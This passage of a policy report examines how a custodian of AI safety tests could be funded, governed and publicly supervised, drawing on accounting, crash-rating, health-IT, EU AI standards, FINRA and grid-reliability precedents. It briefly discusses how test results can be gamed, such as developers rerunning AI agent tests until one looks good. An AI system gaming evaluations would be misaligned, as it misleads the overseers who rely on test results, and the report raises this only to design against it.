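These cases offer little evidence either way about capture by funders. Manufacturers paid dues to the smart grid panel, but like the utilities, they mostly wanted their equipment to work with everyone else's. The companies whose product flaws appear on the CVE list have more reason to want a weak custodian, but their money played no part in the crisis. A custodian of AI tests that relied on dues would be funded as the panel was, but those paying would have a reason to want easier tests.

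McDonald credits the original panel with cutting the time to develop a standard from five years to 18 months or less. At the time, NIST paid for administrators who kept the volunteers' work on schedule. The panel's successor had much less money for this administrative help, which planners often overlook because it doesn't look like technical work.

### How accounting standards got a compulsory levy

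The United States solved part of this problem for accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, has written the rules for American companies' accounts since 1973. For the board's first three decades, its parent foundation raised money by selling publications and asking accounting firms and companies for voluntary contributions. Those contributors had to follow the board's rules and could stop giving if they disliked them.

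A large donor to a standards body may expect special access in return. In early 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, a Senate committee released an email from Enron's auditor about the new international accounting board's request for money. Enron was inclined to give, and it wanted to know whether a contribution would bring extra access to the people who ran the board. The email doesn't show that the board offered any.

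Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Section 109 created an annual fee on companies with publicly traded shares to pay for the standard-setter that the SEC recognises, and the SEC recognised FASB the following year. Each company's bill depends on its share of the stock market:

company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all companies that pay)

Suppose the total fee is $30 million and one company makes up 2% of the market. It pays $600,000, whether FASB's last rule raised or lowered its reported profits. It can't negotiate or withhold this amount. If it leaves the stock market, the formula spreads its share over thousands of other companies, so the board's budget stays the same and each of them pays only slightly more.

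FASB's handling of stock options allows a rough comparison of the board before and after the levy. In 1993 it proposed that companies count options granted to employees as an expense. Companies and senators objected fiercely, and in 1995 it settled for disclosure in a footnote. It tried again after the levy began, and in 2004 it made the expense compulsory, even though the House of Representatives had passed a bill to restrict the requirement.

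The levy probably helped, but other things had changed too. Enron and other scandals had made investors suspicious of flattering accounts, and many companies had already begun counting options as an expense voluntarily. Guaranteed income didn't protect FASB from pressure by Congress, either. In March 2009, during the banking crisis, members of a House subcommittee demanded looser rules on how banks valued troubled assets and threatened to legislate. FASB relaxed the rules within three weeks.

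A levy therefore stops payers from punishing a custodian by withholding money. They can still try to punish it through the legislature, or through the agency that reviews its budget, which for FASB is the SEC. Under an AI levy, some of the pressure would come through Washington instead of company finance departments. That is still an improvement, because a threat made in a public hearing is on the record, while a company can usually decline to renew a contribution without leaving one.

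No law creates such a levy for AI evaluations, and the September accord doesn't oblige its signatories to finance anyone who writes tests.

### The weakness of each source of money

Every source of money either gives somebody influence over the custodian or leaves it without enough contact with its users. If the board knows which of these problems its funding is likely to cause, it can watch for that problem before any test result changes.

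| Source | Failure it invites | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | The money stops when priorities change or an official misses a deadline | Six months before a grant ends, nobody has signed the renewal |
| Membership dues | Small members leave, and the custodian relies more on a few large ones | Membership falls while the five largest members' share of income rises |
| Test fees | The custodian goes easy on customers to keep their business, as credit-rating agencies did with issuers | Companies move to another tester after harsh results, and staff start to discuss how to win them back |
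| Compulsory levy | Payers attack the budget in order to change a standard | Complaints about one particular standard appear in budget reviews |
| Philanthropy | Donors pay for new projects and lose interest in old ones | The number of tests grows while the repair budget stays flat |
| Endowment | The custodian no longer needs its users and becomes slow, or it spends too much of its capital | Fault reports stay open longer, or annual spending rises above about 4% of the fund |

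The smart grid panel, which relied on dues, showed signs of trouble well before it merged, at least in its falling membership. For a body that relies on grants, the warning sign is an approaching end date. CISA must have known for months when the CVE contract would end, but the CVE board got formal warning only in the final days. A custodian could publish the expiry date of each large grant and notify its users when six months remain. This costs nothing and would give users time to complain or look for other money.

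Philanthropic funding keeps the custodian independent of AI companies only if the donor's wealth comes from elsewhere. A foundation with large holdings in an AI company loses money when a test result hurts that company's shares, even if nobody at the foundation ever mentions it. The custodian should ask donors about such holdings and publish the answers.

An endowment gives a custodian the most independence but costs the most to create. A custodian that spends $10 million a year and draws 4% of its fund annually needs a fund of $250 million. Such sums exist, since the proposed sale of .org would have given the Internet Society about four times that. But few donors will put that much into a test that may be obsolete in two years, so an endowment makes more sense for a body with a wide remit that can drop old tests and build new ones.

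### A budget for an AI custodian

Suppose a new custodian takes over the agent-testing protocol and runs a cyber range to check it. The figures below are assumptions for a small body that tests 12 models twice a year.

| Annual cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| 16 technical staff at $300,000 each, including benefits | $4.8 million |
| 4 managers and administrators at $200,000 each | $0.8 million |
| Computing and model access | $2.0 million |
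| New test items and outside experts | $1.0 million |
| Secure facility | $0.9 million |
| Legal advice, insurance and financial audit | $0.5 million |
| Total | $10.0 million |

The computing figure assumes 200 attempts per model, enough to make a 10-point gap between two testers informative. At $400 an attempt, two rounds with 12 models cost $1.92 million. The salaries are well below what the tested companies pay, so the custodian would have to attract people who care about the work or want a few years outside industry.

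Now suppose the money comes from voluntary contributions. The largest AI company gives $3.5 million, the second gives $2 million and four others give $500,000 each. A government grant supplies $1.5 million and a foundation gives $1 million.

Then the largest company leaves after a bad result, and the custodian loses 35% of its income. It still needs the secure facility, managers, lawyers and insurance, which together cost $2.2 million, so the whole cut falls on the $7.8 million that pays for technical staff, computing and new items. In general, if a share *s* of income disappears and a share *f* of costs is fixed, spending on everything else must fall by *s* ÷ (1 − *f*). Here that is 0.35 ÷ 0.78, or 45%. If the custodian spreads the cut evenly, it keeps about nine of its 16 technical staff.

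The organization that maintains the standards could protect the jobs of the people who write the protocol. Nguyen and colleagues want only non-industry money to pay for specifications. The grant and the foundation's gift total $2.5 million, which would cover six of the technical staff, at $1.8 million, and about a third of the fixed costs. The organization could then keep maintaining the definition of a pass after the company left, but the remaining testing work would shrink by 58%.

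| Arrangement | Annual income lost | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | $3.5 million | Technical work shrinks by 45% |
| Voluntary contributions, with the protocol team protected | $3.5 million | Everything except the protocol team's work shrinks by 58% |
| No payer supplies more than 10% | $1.0 million | Technical work shrinks by 13% |
| Compulsory levy on the six companies | None | No cut, but the other five companies' bills rise by 88% |

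The last row shows why the accounting levy would work less well for AI. Thousands of companies share FASB's costs. If six AI developers have to raise $7.5 million and the one that pays $3.5 million goes bankrupt or leaves the country, the other five must cover its share, and the second-largest company's bill rises from $2 million to $3.75 million. The remaining developers would then have good reason to ask Congress for a smaller budget. A levy that also included cloud providers and large business users of AI would spread the cost better and bring in payers who want to know if a model is dangerous.

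Under a 10% limit, the six developers could supply at most 60% of the budget, so the custodian would have to find the remaining $4 million from at least four other payers. Finding them may take years, and in the meantime the custodian will be tempted to make an exception for a generous company.

With $5 million in reserve, half a year's costs, the custodian could cover the missing $3.5 million a year for about 17 months without dismissing anyone. If each company also had to give 12 months' notice, the custodian would have nearly two and a half years to find another funder. But a new body won't have $5 million. The smart grid panel added less than $200,000 a year to its reserves, so government would probably have to provide the money at the handoff.

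These calculations assume that everyone else stays, which is optimistic. If a fall in AI investment causes the largest company to leave, the others will be short of money too. If the second-largest company also leaves, technical work shrinks by 71%. Costs may rise at the same time, because agents that can work on longer tasks use more computing power per attempt.

The largest company can have influence without leaving. A director who knows that seven colleagues could lose their jobs if the company left may delay an awkward report without being asked. This would be hard to identify as capture using Carpenter and Moss's test, because the industry may have done nothing except pay. This is a good reason to limit each company's share of the funding before the first evaluation, when no company knows how it will score.

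A university and a few modest grants are probably enough to support a public coding benchmark, but the agent protocol needs steadier funding. Until Congress creates a levy, government should pay for the protocol team under a contract of at least five years, with a published expiry date and a reserve. This would keep government more involved than an administration may want, but NIST was still paying for the smart grid catalogue seven years after handing it off, and planning for that at the start would have been cheaper.

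## Deciding who votes and who only advises

Once the protocol team has funding, the custodian must still decide who may change the protocol. Suppose testers find that agents need twice the current computing cap to show what they can do. The custodian could let engineers from the tested companies vote on raising the cap, even though their employers have an interest in keeping it low, or it could ask the engineers only for advice and let others decide.

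Three bodies have given industry different roles. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives carmakers no vote. The Certification Commission for Health Information Technology (CCHIT), which approved medical record software in the United States, reserved seats for software vendors. JTC 21, the committee writing European standards for the EU's AI Act, lets almost anyone join through a national standards body.

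### Crash ratings without carmakers' votes

Euro NCAP grew out of crash research by the British government. An association of governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and an insurers' research centre now runs it. Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997, rating seven small cars out of a possible four stars. According to The AA's *Euro NCAP*, the Ford Fiesta did best, with three. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later.

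Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's tests, comparing a car that could pass to a battering ram and saying that nobody could build one that earned four stars (The AA, *20 years of Euro NCAP*, 2017). Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, and Euro NCAP (1997) noted that it was the only one of 13 family cars in its round to do so.

The industry's claim was wrong from the start, because the S40 was already on sale when carmakers made it, and nobody can design a car in five months. Carmakers may have believed the claim, since most had never seen their rivals' cars in this test. But if they had held a veto, Euro NCAP would probably have begun with an easier test.

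People made the same argument again after Euro NCAP raised the top score to five stars. The European Commission's *Car safety* dates the first five-star car, a Renault Laguna, to June 2001. Some people then suggested that five stars was too much to expect of a very small car, until the Renault Modus earned that score in November 2004.

Carmakers have ways to correct a result. When Euro NCAP tested the Volvo S70 in 1998, a production error had left the car without a knee bolster, so Euro NCAP allowed a second frontal test. It later added a test in which the side of the car hits a pole. Volvo paid for one to show that the S70's head airbag worked, and the rating rose from three stars to four.

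This favours the company slightly, because it will pay for an extra test only if it expects a better score. That matters little for a car, which performs much the same in every crash. But an AI agent's results vary from run to run, so a developer might keep buying runs until one looked reassuring. An AI custodian could allow retests, but it should publish every run.

Carmakers' engineers comment on Euro NCAP's draft protocols and join technical discussions, while the association's members make the decisions. Euro NCAP revised its main protocols roughly every two years for much of the 2010s and has since moved to a three-year cycle, with the latest set in force from 2026. It announces changes well in advance because carmakers need years to redesign a car. AI developers can change a model in months, so they need much less notice.

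In Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, Euro NCAP's first chairman, Max Mosley, says the programme has prevented thousands of deaths. EU law also made frontal and side crash tests compulsory for new models from 1998, so it is hard to tell how many of those deaths the ratings prevented. There is clearer evidence that carmakers did not capture the programme, since it kept raising its requirements while they objected.

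### A certifier that its industry founded

Three health technology associations founded CCHIT in 2004 and helped fund it at the start. The best known was the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a trade group whose members included many software vendors. Healthcare IT News' *Critics charge HIMSS-CCHIT connection 'too cozy'* reported that the US health department, HHS, awarded CCHIT a three-year, $7.5 million contract in October 2005. CCHIT also charged vendors for testing.

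In a presentation, CCHIT (2006) said that it had an open call for members and reserved at least two seats each for vendors, health care providers and payers such as insurers, and at least one each for seven other groups. CCHIT published the minutes of its meetings, invited comments on its drafts and posted its responses. The seat minimums guaranteed each group some say, but they didn't limit how many seats a group and its allies could fill.

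This became urgent in 2009, when Congress put $19 billion into health technology and made certified software a condition for much of the money. In April HIMSS asked HHS to recognise CCHIT as the certifying body, according to KFF Health News' *Health Information Technology Lobby Group Rallies Support for Certification Group*. CCHIT's head, Mark Leavitt, had been HIMSS's chief medical officer. According to HealthLeaders, health care analyst Brian Klepper told a federal workgroup that CCHIT's board chairman was also HIMSS's president and that established vendors had too much influence.

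CCHIT answered that it was an independent organisation. Leavitt (2009), in *Certifying Health IT*, denied having any financial ties to vendors and said CCHIT used the federal definition of a conflict of interest: any payment, or more than $10,000 in shares held by the person or a family member. That is a reasonable answer to a charge about money, but Klepper's complaint was about careers and loyalties, which a limit on shareholdings doesn't cover.

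The evidence that CCHIT was close to vendors is stronger than the evidence that they captured it. Fierce Healthcare's *Appearance is everything in CCHIT debate* quoted a newspaper report that most systems still couldn't exchange data easily after three years of certification. Vendors benefit when a hospital can't move its records to a competitor's software. But the difficulty of exchanging data outlasted CCHIT's monopoly, and Congress was still legislating against the blocking of health data in 2016. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would have to show that CCHIT softened or dropped a requirement because vendors wanted it to.

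The suspicion was enough to end CCHIT's special position. In August 2009 the federal workgroup concluded that CCHIT was too closely aligned with the industry. From 2010 the government set the criteria itself and let several organisations certify products, so CCHIT had to compete for vendors' fees. It stopped certifying in early 2014 and closed that November, saying that changes in the federal timetable had made its income too hard to predict.

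Moving the criteria into government removed the most serious conflict of interest. Allowing rival certifiers probably did less for independence, because vendors could now choose which one to pay. It also didn't prevent cheating. In 2017 the vendor eClinicalWorks agreed to pay $155 million to settle a US Justice Department case, without admitting wrongdoing. The department alleged that the company had typed the 16 drug codes it needed for the certification test directly into its software, instead of connecting the software to the full list.

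### An open committee with few active members

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up JTC 21 in 2021. Once the European Commission has approved a JTC 21 standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Companies don't have to use the standards, but for most, using them will be the easiest way to comply.

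JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 participants from LinkedIn, counting people who said they took part and others whom colleagues named in posts. Of these, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society groups. People from companies and consultancies made up 55% of the total.

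That figure could be well off, because the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 of them. The true share would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68% if all of them did. The researchers saw no reason to assume a bias in who reports membership online, but consultants have a reason to report theirs, since committee work can attract clients.

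The committee's secretariat did not answer the researchers' request for a list. The main reply came from the European Commission, which agreed in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was in the majority and said this was to be expected in highly technical work. In February 2026, however, the Commission cited a March 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the response rate.

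Both counts could be accurate. Only 38% of the people on the campaigners' list came from companies, so whether industry has a majority depends on whether consultants count as industry, and consultants filling in a questionnaire may well describe themselves as independent.

In a statement that the Commission attached to its reply, CEN and CENELEC addressed openness rather than numbers. They cited the public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment on a draft through a national body, and a website and newsletter that go beyond their usual practice.

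National standards bodies, not the experts, cast the formal votes, after each has agreed a position with a national committee. Four organisations receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry representatives made up more than half the members of the national AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

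A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. One expert told the researchers about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli explain why a few participants can dominate a body that anyone may join. Private standard-setters argue in technical terms, so an objection carries little weight unless the objector has the expertise to propose an alternative. A first draft is also much easier to change than a text that others have already accepted. Participants therefore need early warning of a committee's plans and enough money to keep sending people for years.

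Expertise alone isn't enough. Büthe and Mattli found that American firms, which had plenty of it, often had less influence over international product standards than European firms. The Europeans had national bodies that passed on information early and presented a single position on their behalf.

An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed JTC 21's work and that at most five wrote the text. A company that employs one of those five has far more influence than its share of the membership suggests. Giving a charity a vote on the finished draft would do little to change that.

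Companies have still lost some arguments. According to one expert in the campaigners' report, large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt an existing ISO management standard for AI. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it covered risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission was able to influence the committee because it can refuse to cite a standard and had officials following the drafts.

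The whole programme is late. The Commission's deadline was August 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small drafting group finish the most delayed standards and to let a standard skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures as exceptional and temporary, and says the working groups will still see every draft.

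When a standard skips the vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A standard could therefore take effect with a serious fault that someone had already pointed out. Leaders of several of the standards projects asked for the consensus process back, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025).

A new calendar followed, with strict time limits for settling comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). As of February 2026, the Commission had still not cited any standard it had requested for the AI Act. Legislators amended the Act later that year, and the European Parliament now expects it to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025), which it updated in October 2026.

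The Commission has also proposed new rules for all European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that they aim to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. Even four years would be far too long for a test of AI agents. The proposal, which isn't law yet, would also add requirements on transparency and inclusivity (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

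### Six votes out of fifteen

Suppose the custodian of the agent protocol has a board of 15 members and needs ten votes to change anything. If the tested companies hold six of the seats, they can block any change by voting together, because only nine other votes remain. A public majority, like the one on FINRA's board, would not prevent this. With *n* seats and *q* votes required, a group can block a decision once it holds *n* − *q* + 1 seats, which here is 15 − 10 + 1 = 6.

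With five industry seats, the other ten members can act only if they all attend and agree. The table assumes that every company opposes a change and that each of the other members independently has a 95% chance of being present and in favour.

| Industry seats | Other members | Other votes the change can afford to lose | Chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | It can't pass | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | None | 60% |
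| 4 | 11 | One | 90% |
| 3 | 12 | Two | 98% |

Even with a cap of one third of the seats, the companies would win four times out of ten. The 95% figure is generous, because members from different public bodies may all hesitate for the same reason, such as a threat to cut their budgets. The chances would then be worse than the table shows.

Lowering the threshold to eight votes would end the companies' veto, because the nine other members could lose one vote and still win. But the six companies could then loosen the protocol with two allies instead of the four they need under the ten-vote rule. Keeping the ten-vote rule and giving companies three seats protects better against both a company veto and a company-led loosening of the protocol.

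Failing to agree on a new standard may do more harm on an AI board than on a car safety board. An old crash test still measures how well a car protects people, but an old computing cap may hide what the latest agents can do. The companies would then benefit from every deadlock.

The board could let changes to the cap take effect by default. Technical staff would propose a new figure every six months, and it would take effect unless ten members voted against it. Six companies would need four allies to stop it. But nine public members couldn't stop a bad proposal either, so the staff would need secure funding from outside the companies.

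### Making the rules hold

A cap on industry seats won't work if it counts only company employees. If one of the ten "independent" members is a consultant whose main client is an AI company, industry has six votes instead of five and regains its veto. Each member should therefore declare their employer, clients and research funders, and the cap should count anyone who gets a substantial share of their income from a tested company. These ties can be hard to see from outside. For example, OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes an agreement to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced a new model.

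The custodian could also follow Euro NCAP and give companies no votes. That is probably the better rule for the computing cap and for any threshold, as long as companies can comment on drafts, get reasons for decisions and ask for a retest. However, Euro NCAP can test any car on sale, while an AI developer can refuse access to a model before its release. The custodian might have to give companies a few voting seats in exchange for that access until a law requires it.

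Public money can help civil society groups with the staying power that Büthe and Mattli describe. The European Commission lists what the EU pays on average each year to the four organisations without votes:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU money per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
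| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums cover standards on every subject, so only part of the money goes to AI. Still, it has given the groups some influence over drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group writing the standards on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. An ETUC representative told the campaigners that attending the meetings and collecting feedback from members was a full-time job.

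Two full-time experts from civil society, paid at the same rate as other technical staff, would cost $600,000 a year, or 6% of the custodian's $10 million budget set out earlier. Outside groups should employ them on contracts of several years so that the custodian can't get rid of them when they object. They should join when staff begin a draft, because most of the choices will have been made by the time of the vote.

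Cooling-off periods are harder to get right. The campaigners' list for JTC 21 included people who had recently left Google and Huawei. A board could make them wait a year before voting, but a long wait would exclude the people who know how current agents behave. The custodian could let them advise the drafting team immediately and make them wait only to vote.

A waiting period after leaving a company doesn't help if the person still owns shares in it. Many former employees of AI companies would exceed CCHIT's $10,000 limit, and those with shares in a private company may be unable to sell them. They should stay out of votes that affect that company while they hold its shares. Board members also need a waiting period before they take a job at a tested company. The custodian may have to pay them during that period, because otherwise few people with other options would agree to serve.

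Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the strict conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. The Commission replied that this would exclude companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason to let these companies' engineers draft and advise, but not to let them vote on the limits for their own products.

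Published votes would let outsiders check whether any of these rules work. Outsiders can't do this for JTC 21, because its minutes and membership list aren't public. The Commission says even the internal list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

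The Commission argued that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. An AI custodian that gives its protocols away wouldn't have that problem, and would need to keep only held-out test items and security details confidential.

CCHIT published its minutes and critics distrusted it anyway, so openness can't make up for leaders who come from the industry. Public votes can also put pressure on members, because an engineer on leave from an AI company may not want that company to see a vote against it. The board could reduce this pressure by denying a vote to anyone with a right to return to a tested company. It should publish everyone else's votes within days, along with each member's employer, clients and reasons. Readers could then check whether members who gave the same reasons also shared an employer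 or client.

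## Keeping public supervision and a way to take the task back

A custodian's board can follow all its voting rules and still adopt a weak protocol, or stop running tests that embarrass its funders. So someone outside the organization needs the power to reject the board's decisions and, as a last resort, to take the work away. The leading American proposals of 2026 would copy the system in which FINRA regulates stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervision.

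### The Hassabis proposal and the Treasury's plan

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, gives the proposed Frontier AI Standards Body more to do than test models before release. It would:

- choose the benchmarks that decide which models count as "frontier-class";
- write the assessment protocols, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that touch national security;
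- update the tests about every quarter and replace saturated ones, meaning those on which most leading models already score near the top;
- consult the companies on its first tests, then build the skill to write secret ones without them;
- coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough.

The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Passing the tests would become compulsory once the protocol had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide this, so a company that disliked the tests could prolong the voluntary stage by disputing them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a similar objection from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He understood the practical case for starting with voluntary review but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory system, with independent audits of compliance.

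Companies had a reason to want a permanent body that summer. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own models at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had gone too far. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly agreed that an outside body should test systems before release and be able to limit access to dangerous ones.

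Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that report, says the regulator would answer to the SEC and let Wall Street and AI companies help set safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear. Gadinis describes a body that would report to a Treasury official instead, so the choice of supervisor may never have been settled.

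Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That now looks very unlikely. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for AI, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it went no further. In August, Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported that Hassabis had become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, and no longer ran DeepMind day to day.

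None of the September accord's four steps creates a shared testing body or gives the SEC a role. On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic's chief executive said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion". By early December the administration had not announced a FINRA-style regulator.

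So far, the United States has adopted self-regulation without the supervisor. The White House task force could revive the idea of a supervisor in its report, due in February. Congress has an alternative in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that, according to Fortune, would place oversight of the most advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework.

### What the SEC can and can't see

A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA. Members pay fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of brokers they employ, so a firm can't stop paying without leaving the business. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry on the current board.

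FINRA sends each proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes most proposals for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change an existing rule itself. In a disciplinary case, a FINRA panel hears the evidence and a second FINRA body hears any appeal. The disciplined firm can then ask the SEC, and after that a federal court, to review the decision.

These are strong powers, but the record is mixed. Kahn collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and whistleblowers say it did little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, thinks the fines are too low, because some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted". It applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG, a securities litigation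 consultancy, found at least 13 that it thought qualified.

SLCG's clients include people who sue brokers, and one year is a short trial period. These complaints also don't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since none of them shows that brokerages caused FINRA to hold back. But they do expose a weakness in the SEC's supervision. The SEC reviews the rules FINRA proposes and the penalties it imposes, but it has nothing to review when FINRA never opens a case. An agency supervising an AI custodian would likewise have nothing to review when the custodian decided not to run a test, so it would have to choose and run some tests itself.

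Other critics make the opposite objection, that self-regulators are opaque private bodies exercising government power. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites an earlier article in the same newspaper that wanted to abolish them for this reason, but concludes that the model may suit AI because federal rulemaking is slow. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts self-regulators only as one part of AI oversight. FINRA's history supports Steele's view, because the SEC still has to bring its own cases.

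### How electricity standards became mandatory

American electricity companies set up a reliability council, now called NERC, in 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast. It wrote voluntary standards for running the grid.

On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. An alarm system at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The outages spread and cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated several of NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

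Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC as the official standard-setter in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. This was nearly four years after the 2003 blackout, even though the industry had already written most of the rules.

FERC can approve a standard or return it, and it can order NERC to write one on a particular subject. It can't write the standard itself. Two cases show how much the resulting speed varies:

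| Problem | What FERC and NERC did | Time to an approved standard |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants failed in extreme cold in February 2011 | Their staff recommended better winter preparation, and NERC at first relied on voluntary guidance | More than ten years, to August 2021 |
| Gunmen damaged a California substation in April 2013 | FERC gave NERC 90 days in March 2014, and NERC delivered in 11 weeks | 19 months, to November 2014 |

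The delay over cold weather was harmful. In February 2021 another freeze caused long blackouts in Texas, and more than 200 people died in the storm. The new standard did not take effect until April 2023.

The substation standard was easier to write because it was narrower, but the deadline clearly mattered too. FERC could not have imposed its own text in either case. In 2010 it also had to tell NERC to change its voting rules, because the industry members who vote on standards could reject NERC's answer to a federal order. NERC then gave its board a way to bypass a failed vote.

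Thomas would give an AI supervisor both agencies' powers. It could request a rule by a fixed date, as FERC can, and write its own if the response was inadequate, as the SEC can. The threat of a rule written by the supervisor would give companies a reason to draft promptly. This design is better than either agency's, provided the supervisor has staff who could write the rule.

Even FERC's fast route would be too slow for some parts of an AI protocol. If the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds in 90 days. A supervisor could instead approve a method for setting the computing cap and let the custodian's staff apply it whenever new models appear.

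Finding a capable supervisor may be harder than defining its powers. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances for the job, and would build the agency around CAISI. But Kahn reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic.

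Since the president can now dismiss the heads of almost any agency, Thomas relies on the self-regulator's board for independence. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, only the board could remove a governor, and terms would last more than four years. But each new governor would need majority support from both groups, so on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block an independent candidate they considered too strict. Thomas reasonably wants governors whom the industry respects, but consulting the industry would achieve much of that without giving it a veto.

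Thomas would also not let the self-regulator define "frontier developer", because its existing members could choose a definition that suits them. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks that determine who qualifies. Thomas is right on this point, because the definition determines who has to submit a model.

### The constitutional limit on private power

The private nondelegation doctrine also limits an American custodian, because it bars Congress from giving a private body the final say over other people's legal rights. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours and wages that bound the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law under which producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

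The Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those estimates to set the charge. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and makes the policy, while the company does calculations under FCC rules.

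The case is encouraging for a custodian that applies an approved method to the computing cap. But it also shows that the doctrine may require little active supervision, since the company's estimates take effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An agency could satisfy the Constitution by approving every document an AI custodian sent it, without protecting anyone.

Enforcement has caused FINRA more trouble. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, decided in November 2024, a brokerage challenged a fast-track procedure under which FINRA could have expelled it from the industry. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that this probably broke the private nondelegation rule, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official reviewed the decision. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review had run out. The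 ruling was preliminary and narrow. The court let the FINRA hearing go ahead and did not decide whether FINRA's overall structure was constitutional.

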